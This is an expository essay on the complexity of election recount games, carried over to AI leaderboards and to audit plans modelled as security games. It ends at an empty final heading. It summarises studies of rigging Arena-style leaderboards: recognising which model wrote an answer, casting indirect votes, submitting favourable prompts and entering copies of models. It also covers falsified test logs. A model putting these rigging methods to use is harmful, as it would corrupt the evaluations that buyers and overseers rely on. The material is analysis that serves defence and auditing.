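The Σ₂ᵖ proof for weighted districts starts from Sub-Subset Sum, a problem Elkind and colleagues introduce. Given a list of integers and a number ℓ, the task is to pick ℓ of the integers so that no non-empty selection from them adds up to zero. For example, if the list is 1, 2, −3, −4 and ℓ = 3, picking 1, 2 and −3 fails because they sum to zero, but picking 1, 2 and −4 works. As in the attacker's problem, the first choice has to withstand every possible selection from it.

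The reduction turns this list into an election in which the attacker can alter four districts and the defender can restore three.

| Districts | Weight for a | Weight for b | Weight for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small districts for 1 and 2 | 0 | 3 and 6 | 0 |
| Small districts for −3 and −4 | 0 | 0 | 9 and 12 |
| One large district | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Districts the attacker cannot touch | 65 | 21 | 43 |
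| Total | 65 | 63 | 64 |

Suppose the attacker swaps p and b in the large district and in the small ones for 1, 2 and −4. The reported weights are then 94 for p, 65 for a and 33 for b. Since p has slightly more true support than b, the defender can improve on p only by making candidate a win.

The defender has to restore the large district, because otherwise p keeps at least 85. That leaves two recounts for three small districts, so at least one stays altered. Let s be the net weight that the remaining alterations move from b to p, so that b has 63 − s and p has 64 + s. Every alteration is a multiple of 3, so a's 65 is the highest weight only when s is zero. The three small alterations are +3, +6 and −12, and no combination of them adds up to zero, so the attack succeeds.

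If the attacker had chosen the districts for 1, 2 and −3 instead, the alterations would have been +3, +6 and −9. The defender could then restore the large district and leave the three small ones altered, and candidate a would win by 65 to 64 to 63. In general, the attacker can win exactly when the original list contains ℓ integers of which no selection sums to zero.

Elkind and colleagues prove that Sub-Subset Sum is Σ₂ᵖ-complete by starting from an older game in which two players choose numbers from separate lists. The second player tries to make the combined total equal a target, and the first tries to prevent this. The proof merges the lists into one by writing the numbers in binary and adding blocks of digits as labels. The second player can match those blocks only by following the pattern of the original game.

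### Making the defender elect p

Sometimes an attacker who wants p to win can succeed only by taking votes away from p. Elkind and colleagues show this with an example of 19 voters in 12 districts, where the attacker can alter two districts completely and the defender can restore one.

| District | a | p | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| District 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Districts 3 to 8, each | 1 | 0 | 0 |
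| Districts 9 to 12, each | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 4 |

The attacker can't win by moving votes only to p. If the attacker takes district 2 and one of a's single votes, p leads 10 to 5, but recounting district 2 puts a back in front, 8 to 7. No other attack of this type works either, because the defender can always recount so that a has at least 8 votes and p has at most 7.

The winning attack gives p's six votes in district 1 to b and a's three votes in district 2 to p. The reported totals are 10 for b, 6 for a and 3 for p. The defender now has three options:

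| Recount | a | p | b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 10 | b |
| District 1 | 6 | 9 | 4 | p |
| District 2 | 9 | 0 | 10 | b |

Candidate a can't win in any of them. The defender prefers p, who has six true votes, to b, who has four, so it recounts district 1. The recount corrects a real falsification but elects the attacker's candidate. The same attack works under the district rule if each district's weight equals its number of voters.

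The attack depends on the defender choosing the best outcome still available after the tampering. If the defender could credibly promise beforehand never to recount a district in p's favour, b would stay in office, and an attacker who cares only about p would gain nothing from this attack. The recount game doesn't allow such a promise, because the defender chooses only after seeing the altered counts, which gives the defender more information but also lets the attacker predict the choice.

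Elkind and colleagues use the same trick to prove that the attacker's problem is NP-complete for districts with equal weights. There too, p is behind in the reported count, and the defender's best recount makes p the winner.

### Tampering that only helps p

Such attacks are hard to organise. Elkind and colleagues note that local officials may find it difficult to follow complex instructions, whereas anyone can understand an order to give votes to p. They call an attack regular if it only shifts support to p. This means that no other candidate gains votes in any altered district under the total-votes rule, and that p wins every altered district under the district rule.

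After a regular attack, restoring a district can only lower p's total and can never lower anyone else's. No rival has more votes in the reported count than in the true one, and p never has fewer. A candidate with less true support than p therefore can't overtake p, whatever the defender recounts. This rules out the trick with b, and it makes a simple method for the defender possible, which Elkind and colleagues call greedy recounting:

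1. Start with p as the provisional winner.
2. Take a candidate c with more true support than p, and calculate for each altered district how much restoring it would improve c's position relative to p.
3. Restore the B_D districts with the largest improvements, on paper, and note who wins. If the winner has more true support than p, add that candidate to the list of provisional winners.
4. Repeat this for every candidate with more true support than p, and then carry out the recounts that elect the provisional winner with the most true support.

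If any set of recounts within the budget can keep p out of office, greedy recounting finds one. Suppose some such set makes c the winner. The districts in step 3 improve c's position relative to p at least as much as that set does, so c still beats p and someone other than p wins. Only candidates with more true support than p can overtake p.

But greedy recounting doesn't always find the best winner. Suppose the attacker moved one vote from a to p in each of 200 districts, ten votes from b to p in another district, and six votes from b to p in one more. The true totals are 411 for a, 219 for b and none for p, and the reported totals are 211, 203 and 216. The defender can recount only one district.

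Restoring the six-vote district gives a 211 votes, p 210 and b 209, so a, the true winner, takes office. But greedy recounting picks the ten-vote district for candidate a, because that lowers p the most, and this leaves b with 213 votes to a's 211. It picks the same district for candidate b, so b is the final choice, with about 53% of a's true support.

Elkind and colleagues prove that the winner under greedy recounting always has at least half the true support of the best winner the defender could achieve. Let c be that best winner, with S true votes, and let d be the number of c's votes that p still holds after the greedy recounts for c. Then c has S − d votes and p has at least d. Since c isn't behind p, d is at most S/2, so c has at least S/2 votes. Whoever wins has at least as many votes as c, and after a regular attack no rival's count exceeds that rival's true support, so the winner's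 true support is at least S/2.

No fast method can guarantee a fixed fraction above one half unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are fast to check is also fast to solve. The proof uses elections like the one with 411 and 219 votes, but with more districts in which b lost votes to p. Each of these districts represents a number from a list, and a can win only if the defender restores exactly half of the votes that b lost. Finding the right districts means splitting the list into two groups with equal sums, an NP-complete problem called Partition. Any other recount elects b or p, neither of whom has much more than half of a's true support, so a method with a better guarantee would have to elect a whenever possible, which would solve Partition. The result holds with three candidates and under both voting rules.

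Restricting the attacker to regular attacks also makes planning easier, but only under the district rule. The attacker's problem then drops from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to solvable in polynomial time, even when districts have different weights. The attacker starts with the heaviest districts that can be changed in p's favour and runs greedy recounting to check whether the attack survives. If some candidate c can still defeat p, the attacker commits to the heaviest available district that c truly won, fills the rest of the budget with the heaviest remaining districts and tests again. This repeats until an attack survives or the attacker runs out of budget or of districts to take from c. If the attacker runs out of either, no regular attack can win.

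For example, suppose candidate a truly has weight 30, including one district of weight 7 that the attacker can alter. Candidate b has districts of weight 12, 8 and 8, all open to attack, and p has weight 12. The attacker can alter three districts and the defender can restore one. If the attacker takes the three heaviest districts, all from b, p rises to 40, but the defender can restore the district of weight 12, which leaves p with 28, and a wins with 30. The attacker therefore commits to taking a's district of weight 7 and adds b's districts of weight 12 and 8, which gives p 39 and leaves a with 23. The defender's most promising reply is to restore a's district, but p still wins by 32 to 30.

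Under the total-votes rule, the attacker's problem remains NP-complete for regular attacks, because the attacks in the Subset Sum proof already move votes only to p.

### Does hardness protect the defender?

The difficulty of finding a winning attack may itself discourage fraud. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested in 1989 that computational hardness could stop voters from gaining by misreporting their preferences, and *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era* (2024) calls this kind of protection a "complexity shield". *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) gives one justification, which is that the manipulators may be software agents that lack both human intuition and the computing power to solve NP-hard problems. This assumption is weak if the attacker can run an ordinary integer-programming solver.

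NP-hardness is also weaker protection than the word "shield" suggests. As *Elections in the Post-Quantum Era* explains, the standard assumption is only that no algorithm can solve all instances, give optimal solutions and run in polynomial time at once. An attacker can give up any one of these. The method only has to work on the election being rigged. The attack has to win, but it needn't use the fewest possible districts. A slow computation is also acceptable if it finishes in time.

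An attacker could alternate between two solvers. The first searches for an attack that survives every recount on a list, and the second searches for a recount that defeats that attack. If the second finds one, the attacker adds it to the list and repeats the search. This may take very long in the worst case, but the attacker can stop as soon as the second solver finds that no recount defeats the current attack.

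Research on manipulation, in which voters misreport their preferences, gives some idea of how often worst-case hardness matters. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) argues that hardness is a practical barrier only if manipulation is hard in most instances, or at least on average, and cites several papers suggesting that it is often relatively easy on average. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) cites experiments in which Walsh found the single transferable vote easy to manipulate in practice, although manipulation under that rule is NP-hard even for one voter. The paper concludes that computational hardness is an ineffective barrier in many settings.

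*Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* reasonably defends worst-case analysis, arguing that we should show a problem is ever hard before asking how often it is hard, and that some average-case models prove less than people think. Misreporting a ranking as a voter is also very different from rewriting district counts as an attacker, so the experiments on voters weaken only the general argument that computational hardness protects elections. For the recount game itself, *A Parameterized Perspective on Attacking and Defending Elections* found that the problems stay hard when the parameter is either player's budget, so a small budget doesn't remove the worst cases for the attacker either. The problems do become fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the number of voters.

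The more serious problem with the shield is that the defender's task is hard too. The Σ₂ᵖ result assumes a defender who always finds the best recount, and real defenders may not. In the Sub-Subset Sum election, the attack on the districts for 1, 2 and −3 fails against a perfect defender, who restores only the large district. A defender who restores the large district and uses the other two recounts on small ones fails to elect candidate a. An attacker facing such a defender therefore has more winning attacks.

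Planning is also easier if the defender follows a fast rule that the attacker knows. The attacker can then test a proposed attack by running the rule, which brings the problem down from Σ₂ᵖ to NP. The problem can still be hard, because the NP-hardness results for a defender with no budget apply whatever rule the defender uses, as Elkind and colleagues point out.

For regular attacks under the district rule, computational hardness favours the attacker, who can plan the best such attack in polynomial time, while the defender's search for the best achievable winner remains NP-hard. The defender can use greedy recounting to find out quickly whether p can be kept out of office, but a carefully planned attack ensures that p can't be. A larger recount budget is more dependable protection, because a defender who can restore as many districts as the attacker can alter doesn't have to choose among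 the altered districts.

### What remains open

Elkind and colleagues could not determine whether the attacker's problem under the total-votes rule is Σ₂ᵖ-complete or easier. They consider completeness plausible and conjecture it for weighted districts with numbers in unary. They also ask whether their Σ₂ᵖ result still holds if the attacker can change every vote in any chosen district. Their proof needs districts that the attacker cannot tamper with, such as the one in the example that gives a weight of 65 to candidate *a*. No later paper appears to have settled any of these questions, and Elkind and colleagues still refer to an "almost complete picture" in the abstract of their 2021 journal version.

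General tools for such proofs have improved since then. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (2026) describes a type of reduction suited to extending NP-completeness results to Σ₂ᵖ and higher classes, but nobody seems to have applied it to recounts.

The suggested parameterized analysis appeared in 2020 in *A Parameterized Perspective on Attacking and Defending Elections*. Two other suggestions concern the model. One is to study other voting rules, such as plurality with a runoff, which organisations often use to elect leaders. The other is to let the defender divide a budget between guarding districts before the attack and recounting them afterwards.

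## Votes and scores that rank AI models

In AI, the closest counterpart to the recount game is a ranking of models. Suppose a company wants to buy the best of several language models. It gives each model the same 10,000 test questions and stores the results in 100 batches, each with one score per model. It will buy the model with the highest total. Someone who favours model p then changes the scores in some of the batches. The company can re-mark only a few batches and has to choose which ones.

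| Recount game | Ranking of AI models |
|---|---|
| Ballot | A marked test answer, or a user's vote for the better of two answers |
| District | A batch of results that someone re-scores together |
| Candidate | A model |
| Recount | Re-scoring a batch |
| Total-votes rule | The highest total score wins |
| District rule | The model that wins the most tests is first, with important tests counting for more |

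A ballot counts for only one candidate, so the attacker in the recount game can't change a district's total. But someone who rewrites test scores can raise p's score without lowering any other model's, since several models can answer the same question correctly. The buyer's problem is still NP-hard with three models, because the districts in Elkind and colleagues' Subset Sum proof, where votes move between b and p, are also possible batches of test scores.

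How much the buyer re-scores at a time matters more. If each re-check covers one model's answers in one batch, it changes only that model's total, so corrections can't cancel out and the choice becomes easy. To put model a first, the buyer picks a number of re-checks to use on a and applies them to the batches that understate a's score the most. The buyer then counts how many re-checks it takes to bring each rival below a, starting with the batches that overstate that rival the most. Trying every possible number for a shows whether the budget is large enough.

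Re-scoring one model at a time isn't always possible. If the attacker changed the answer key to a question, correcting the key can change every model's score. Such a question resembles a small district where several rivals gained false votes, the pattern behind the hardness result for many candidates. Rankings based on users' votes also link the models, because each vote compares two of them.

### How Bradley–Terry ratings work

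Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the best-known ranking of this kind. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, and Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Developers also train models on votes like these, so a false vote affects what a model learns.

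Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. Each AI model i has a score θᵢ, and the chance that it beats model j is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The leaderboard picks the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With these scores, the number of wins that the formula predicts for each model equals the number it actually has:

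Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Here Wᵢ is the number of votes that model i won, and nᵢⱼ is the number of votes between i and j. The ratings therefore depend only on each model's total wins and the number of votes between each pair. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) notes that no other statistical model of paired comparisons has this property.

Correcting one false vote in a vote count always moves one vote. In a Bradley–Terry rating, it moves one win from one model to another, but the effect on the ratings varies. On Arena's published scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If two models have split 100 votes evenly, changing one vote opens a gap of 7 points. If they have split 1,000 votes evenly, the gap is only 0.7 points. If one model leads by 90 votes to 10, moving one vote from the other model to the leader widens the gap by 20 points.

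A vote can also change the order of two models that it doesn't involve. Suppose p has met only c, a has met only d, and p and a have each won 60 of their 100 votes. If c and d have split 100 votes evenly, p and a have the same rating. If one of d's votes goes to c instead, c moves 7 points ahead of d. Since p's rating depends on its results against c, p also moves 7 points ahead of a, although neither has gained or lost a vote.

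These effects do not change the order of the models if users have compared every pair equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that ranking by rating then gives the same order as ranking by number of wins. Real leaderboards are less balanced, because some models take part in far more comparisons than others.

### How few votes decide first place

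Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, measured how many votes must be removed to change the top of a leaderboard. Their method estimates how much the gap between two models would shrink without each vote, removes the votes with the largest effects and recalculates the ratings. Recalculating the ratings confirms every change they report, but the method may miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also change the top. The method takes less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

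| Source of the votes | Total votes | Removals that changed first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (general chat) | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

In the two votes on Chatbot Arena, the second-placed model, GPT-4-1106-preview, lost to models in 43rd and 45th place. Removing those votes moved it into first place. The leader had only a tiny advantage. A ranking that treats such close models as tied was harder to change, but removing 29 votes still altered the group of models in first place.

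Random removals had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On the other leaderboards, it stayed the same in every trial. A random audit of 1% of the votes would have only a 2% chance of including either of the two decisive votes.

An auditor who wants to protect first place could therefore start with the votes that affect it most. The method for finding these votes doesn't require the truth about any vote, but it can't tell a forged vote from an honest one. A language model reviewed the two decisive votes and found both unusual, but unusual votes may still be honest. There is also no obvious way to re-verify a preference, because a second person may honestly prefer the other answer, whereas re-marking a maths answer should give the same result.

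### Rigging a leaderboard

Several groups have simulated attacks on copies of Arena's data. The simplest attack is to work out which model wrote each answer and vote for the favoured model whenever it appears. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested this on about 1.7 million historical votes. It took 696 votes to move the second-placed model into first place and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model there. The last-placed of the 129 models needed only 381 votes to rise four places, partly because it had fewer votes to begin with.

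Few pairs include the favoured model, so this attack needed about 45,000 prompts to cast its 696 votes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who votes on every pair, choosing whichever vote helps the favoured model indirectly. With 20,000 new votes, this attacker gained about ten places on average, while one who voted only on pairs that included the favoured model gained about four. The indirect method gained five or six places even when the favoured model never appeared.

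The indirect attack isn't regular in the recount game's sense, because it gives false wins to models other than p. The guarantee for greedy recounting therefore doesn't apply. The simulated attackers also add votes instead of altering existing ones. An added vote has no earlier value to restore, so the defender can only delete it.

More recent tests suggest that the weakness remains. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, worked with about 100,000 votes on 55 models and let the attacker cast up to 10,000 more. The best strategy raised some models by 20 places, and about 2,000 votes were often enough to gain two or three. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so Arena's main text leaderboard, with more than five million votes, is harder to move.

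Fleisig and colleagues also moved models up the rankings without casting false votes. Entering only prompts that suit the favoured model, in this case prompts in Hungarian, raised one model from 33rd place to 18th. Submitting copies of a model that the favoured one usually beats, but its rivals beat less often, raised one model from 19th place to 4th. The two methods together raised a model by up to 45 places.

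Companies can also benefit from entering copies of their own models. Hays and colleagues point out that each copy gets a separate set of votes and so another chance of a lucky rating. Luck matters because the models are closely matched. At the time of their paper, the top model on Arena was winning only 58% of its comparisons with the 20th.

Re-checking votes does not stop these methods, because every vote is honest. The remedies change the ranking rules. Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all receive the lowest rating among them, which removes most of the benefit of a copy that rates highly by luck. Fleisig and colleagues tested a formula that gives more weight to wins by strong models. With this formula, the largest gain from adding copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly,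 from 2.74 to 2.81.

The usual defence against false votes is to make them expensive or filter them out. *Exploring and Mitigating* puts the cost of an attack on an undefended leaderboard at about $440, most of it for learning to recognise the models. Its researchers worked with Arena on logins, limits on how often each user can vote, and tests that flag users with improbable voting patterns. An attacker can pass these tests by voting in line with the public ranking on pairs that don't matter to the attack. Publishing a slightly inaccurate ranking would expose such an attacker, but it would also mislead everyone else. Arena told the researchers that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

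Filtering individual votes works less well. Min and colleagues tried discarding every vote in which a model lost despite an expected chance of winning above 70%, but the indirect attacks still moved the target model up six or seven places. Such a filter also discards honest votes with unexpected results, such as the two that decided first place in Huang and colleagues' data.

### Which recount results carry over

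When a verdict has only two outcomes, the defender can choose records by the size of their corrections, largest first, for the same reason as in a two-candidate election. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it broke a safety rule in at most 100 logged tests, and the log shows 70 violations. Three batches are false, and re-scoring them would add 20, 12 and 9 violations. A defender who can re-score two batches should choose the first two, because they are the only pair that reverses the verdict, raising the total to 102.

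This method assumes that every re-check takes the same computing time. If some batches take longer than others, the auditor has to weigh the size of each correction against the time needed to re-check it. Choosing the batches is then a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, although dynamic programming solves it quickly when the numbers are moderate.

The number of limits also affects how hard the audit is. Suppose a release depends on several limits, and someone has falsified the log to make a safe model look unsafe. To clear the model, the auditor has to bring every total below its limit, but a correction that lowers one total may raise another. Choosing which records to re-check can then be as hard as in a three-candidate election. Showing that a model breaks at least one limit is still easy, because the auditor can examine the limits one at a time.

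The hard case returns when three models are compared by batches of votes, even with Bradley–Terry ratings. To adapt the four-district example, suppose users have compared each pair of models a, b and p 48 times, so the ratings rank the models by total wins. The true totals are 50 wins for a and 47 each for b and p. The attacker altered four batches of votes between b and p, moving 20 and 4 wins from b to p in two of them and 8 and 12 wins from p to b in the other two. The reported totals are 50 for a, 43 for b and 51 for p.

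The defender can restore up to three batches, but a comes first only if the defender restores the 4-vote batch and nothing else. The other three alterations then cancel out, leaving b and p with 47 wins each. Any other choice within the budget gives b or p at least 51. Any Subset Sum list can be turned into votes this way, so choosing which batches to restore is NP-hard for Bradley–Terry rankings of three models, provided the vote counts can be huge.

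If the defender can re-check votes one at a time, the difficulty of choosing which ones to re-check depends on how evenly users compared the models. When every model has the same number of comparisons, each vote has equal weight and goes to one of two models. This is a case of the recount problem with equal districts, and the network-flow method solves it quickly for any number of models.

When some pairs of models met more often than others, counting wins no longer gives the ranking, but the dynamic-programming method still works for a few models. Correcting an altered vote doesn't change how often each pair met, so the new ratings depend only on the new win totals. The defender can list every set of win totals it can reach, calculate the ratings for each and see which model comes first. This is practical for three models and a few thousand votes, but infeasible for the 55 models in the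 data of Fleisig and colleagues. If the attacker added votes, the defender must also record in the table how many comparisons remain for each pair.

Integer programming is also less useful with unequal comparisons. It requires each correction to have a fixed effect on the lead, but here the effect depends on which other votes the defender corrects. Sorting votes by estimated influence has the same limitation, so Huang and colleagues recalculate the ratings at the end.

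Leaderboards resemble the hard recount examples more than ordinary elections because they have many close rivals. Fleisig and colleagues found that models just below a dense group of rivals were among the easiest to move, since a small change in rating takes them past several others. The hardest cases also require records that affect several models at once, such as a changed answer key or a large batch of votes. A leaderboard that stores and re-checks votes individually avoids some of these cases.

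### What the defender must already know

The recount game's assumption that the defender knows the true counts fits AI less well. A developer who knew every true score could rank the models by those scores and publish the ranking, without choosing any records to restore. An election defender who knows the true counts still needs a recount to change the official tally.

The best reply to this objection is that an AI ranking can be official in the same sense. Suppose a company buying a model changes a recorded score only after an independent examiner has re-marked the batch, and charges the bidders for each examination. A losing bidder that kept its own copy of the answers might know exactly which batches are false but be unable to afford to correct them all. It would have to choose which ones to correct, which is the problem Elkind and colleagues study. This applies only where the rules require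 proof for each batch. The operator of a public leaderboard can delete suspicious votes and recalculate the ratings at any time.

The game can also be useful when the defender can estimate the true results without a recount, as independent polls allow in an election. For AI tests, an automatic marker could roughly mark every batch, and human experts could then re-mark the few that seem most worth correcting. Estimates don't make the problem easier in the worst case, because they may be exact, so a method that always made the best use of them would also solve the recount game.

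Estimates are much more useful for a pass/fail verdict than for a ranking of three models. If every estimated correction is within e of the true one, re-scoring the B batches with the largest estimates gives a total correction at most 2Be below the best possible. With five re-checks and estimates accurate to within two violations, the shortfall is at most 20 violations, which matters only if the count is close to the pass/fail threshold.

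With three models, a small estimation error can put the wrong one first. In the example with 48 comparisons per pair, suppose the defender estimates the 20-vote alteration at 16. Restoring that batch together with the 12-vote one then seems to put model a first, but it actually gives model b 51 wins to a's 50. The defender could avoid this mistake by restoring only the 4-vote batch, but the estimates give no reason to prefer that choice. Estimates help even less when two votes decide first place on a leaderboard.

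A developer who has neither the true scores nor good estimates of them has to find the false records before correcting any, and has to search in a way the attacker can't predict.

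## Audit plans fixed in advance: patrols and hospital access logs

An auditor who doesn't know which records are false faces much the same problem as airport police. The police can't guard every terminal at once, and anyone planning an attack can watch where they go. Game theorists model this as a security game, in which a defender spreads a few guards or checks over a set of targets and an attacker picks one to attack. The defender first commits to a mixed strategy, and the attacker may know its probabilities.

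Each target has four payoffs, because the defender and the attacker each get one amount if the target is attacked while covered and another if it is attacked while uncovered. These can be any numbers, as long as covering a target helps the defender and hurts the attacker. This condition can fail in the recount game, where recounting a district can put the wrong candidate in office.

### Three targets and one check

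Suppose an attacker will alter one of three records. The records are worth 10, 6 and 2 to the attacker if unchecked, and nothing if checked. The auditor can check one record.

| Plan | Coverage of the record worth 10 | Coverage of the record worth 6 | Coverage of the record worth 2 | Most the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always check the most valuable record | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6 |
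| Pick a record uniformly at random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.67 |
| Best plan | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | 3.75 |

If the auditor always checks the most valuable record, the attacker alters the one worth 6. Under uniform sampling, the attacker alters the one worth 10 and gets away with it two times out of three. The best plan makes these two records equally attractive. As in *Governing the KV Cache*, each gets a coverage of 1 − u/v, where v is its value and u is the attacker's expected gain. The two probabilities have to add up to one check:

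(1 − u/10) + (1 − u/6) = 1.

This gives u = 3.75. The record worth 2 needs no coverage, because the attacker can expect more from either of the other two. Shifting coverage from one of those two to the other would make the first more attractive.

A second check would reduce the attacker's expected gain to about 1.3, so the record worth 2 would also need some coverage. The auditor would check the records worth 10, 6 and 2 with probabilities of 87%, 78% and 35%. To do this, the auditor would randomly leave out one record, choosing the one worth 10 with a probability of 13%, the one worth 6 with 22% and the one worth 2 with 65%.

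The plan depends on how well the auditor knows what each record is worth to the attacker. If the third record is actually worth 5, the one-check plan never checks it, and the attacker gains 5. With the right values, the auditor could have limited that gain to about 4.3. The plan based on the wrong values still does better than uniform sampling.

### Airports and air marshals

Los Angeles International Airport was one of the first places to use a security game. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes the airport's program, ARMOR, which helps police decide where to set up checkpoints on the roads to the terminals and where to patrol with bomb-sniffing dogs. The US Federal Air Marshal Service uses a similar program, IRIS, to assign armed officers to passenger flights. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) reports that the US Coast Guard uses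 security games to schedule the boats that protect the Staten Island ferries, and that organisations in Malaysia have tested them for protecting wildlife. Researchers have also proposed security games for overseeing AI systems.

These deployments show that security agencies can use the method, but neither paper offers evidence that attacks became less likely. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because attacks on airports are rare and nobody can count the ones that patrols deterred.

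The agencies' programs assume that attackers watch the patrols before they strike. An attacker who hasn't watched them has to guess the plan, so the two sides in effect move at the same time. The usual solution is then a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. In general, a defender may need a different plan for each case. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that one plan works for both if, for any set of targets a guard could cover, the defender can choose to cover only some of them. This is always true when each check covers a single target, so an auditor who checks records one at a time doesn't need to find out whether the attacker knows the audit plan. The result no longer holds if the attacker can hit several targets at once, and in the paper's experiments the two plans then differed in a relatively large number of games.

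### When the best plan is easy to compute

If one attacker hits one target and the defender can send each guard to any target, the defender can compute the best plan quickly by solving one linear program for each target, even when the two sides value the targets differently. Each program finds the coverage probabilities that are best for the defender among those that make that target the attacker's best choice. The defender then uses the best of the resulting plans.

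Practical limits on the guards can make the problem much harder. Xu shows that the difficulty depends on a simpler problem, in which the defender knows how likely the attacker is to hit each target and must choose which targets to cover. Each target's weight is the probability of an attack there multiplied by the benefit of covering it. The defender's best response is to cover the permitted set of targets with the greatest total weight.

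| Limits on the defender | Finding the best response | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Each guard can cover any one target, as at Los Angeles airport | Pick the largest weights | Fast |
| Each guard can cover only certain targets, such as those near one police station | Match guards to targets | Fast |
| Boats can move only so far between one time and the next | Find the best routes through a network | Fast |
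| Each air marshal covers a series of connecting flights | Choose overlapping sets that cover the most weight | NP-hard in general |
| Each airline passenger needs a combination of screening machines | Pack passengers into limited machine time | NP-hard in general |

Xu proves that an equilibrium can be found quickly exactly when the best response can, whatever the payoffs. This holds whether one player moves first or both move simultaneously.

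One half of the proof turns a method for best responses into a method for equilibria, and a version of it works in practice. In the three-record example, the auditor can start with a single plan, checking the record worth 10. The attacker's best response is to alter the record worth 6, and the auditor's best response to that is to check the record worth 6. In the equilibrium with these two plans, the auditor checks the record worth 10 with a probability of 62.5% and the one worth 6 with a probability of 37.5%, while the attacker alters them with probabilities of 37.5% and 62.5%. The records' weights are then 10 × 0.375 and 6 × 0.625, both 3.75, and the third record has a weight of zero. No other check has a higher weight, so the auditor has found the equilibrium without listing every plan. That saves little work with three records, but the number of possible plans is enormous with hundreds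 of records and dozens of checks.

In the other half of the proof, Xu shows that any fast method for finding equilibria would also yield a fast method for computing best responses. Before this result, it seemed possible that equilibria were easier to find, and researchers had tried to solve security games without computing best responses.

An auditor who can pick records one by one, with each check using the same share of the budget, faces the airport police's problem. If each re-run covers a group of records and the groups overlap, the auditor faces the air marshals' problem. In both cases the weights are never negative, so an extra check never leaves the auditor worse off. In the recount problem, corrections can cancel each other out, which makes it hard for a different reason.

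### Several targets and several kinds of attacker

Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk (2016) note in *Catcher-Evader Games* that the defender's problem as first mover is also NP-hard if a single attacker can hit several targets, although, as with recounts among three candidates, that result relies on very large numbers. They prove that the problem is NP-hard even when all the numbers are small if the defender faces several possible types of attacker, even when each hits only one target. A hospital, for example, may not know whether to expect an employee who is curious about celebrities or one who is spying on a neighbour.

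The proof starts from Satisfiability, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each variable becomes two targets, one for the variable and one for its opposite, and the defender has as many guards as there are variables. Always covering a target means that its statement is false. Some types of attacker do enormous damage if the defender ever covers both targets in a pair, and others do so if the defender ever covers every target in one condition. Against a third group, the defender does better by covering targets all the time instead of occasionally. The defender can reach a certain payoff only by covering exactly one target in each pair and leaving at least one target open in each condition, and the targets left open then give a solution to the original problem.

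A plan for simultaneous moves may be easier to find. Li and colleagues give a method that needed few rounds in experiments, but they could not prove that it is always fast. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) asks whether any polynomial-time method exists, and the question was still open in October 2026. In ordinary two-player games, the first mover's plan is easier to compute, so the reverse seems true here. Conitzer also cites an analysis by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra indicating that, apart from special cases, the defender can use the plan from any equilibrium without knowing which one the attacker has in mind.

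### Guarding polling places before an attack

Some attacks, such as those on elections, succeed only by hitting several targets together. *Optimally Protecting Elections* (Yin, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2016) introduced a game in which an attacker deletes votes at polling places to stop one candidate from winning, and a defender can choose at random which places to guard. In the paper, guarding can mean physical security or frequent audits of particular polling places.

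Suppose candidate *a* leads by ten votes overall. In three polling places *a* leads by 8, 6 and 5 votes, and in the others *a* trails by a combined 9 votes. An attacker who can delete two polling places can defeat *a* by deleting any two of these three. If the defender can guard only one place and always guards the same one, the attacker deletes the other two and succeeds. If the defender instead guards each of the three with probability one third, any pair the attacker chooses has a one-in-three chance of being unguarded. Uniform sampling is the best plan even though the three places differ in size, because every successful attack needs two of them. A defender who could wait and restore one of the deleted places, as in the recount game, would stop the attack every time.

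Yin and colleagues show that when the candidate with the most votes wins, an attack on an unguarded election is computationally easy to plan, but preventing such attacks is NP-hard.

Yin and colleagues compute the defender's plan with a method called double oracle. It starts with a few plans for each side and solves the small game limited to those plans. It then finds each side's best response to the other's mixed strategy, adds these responses to the game and solves it again. It repeats this until neither side can improve.

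### Hospital audits and the cost of punishment

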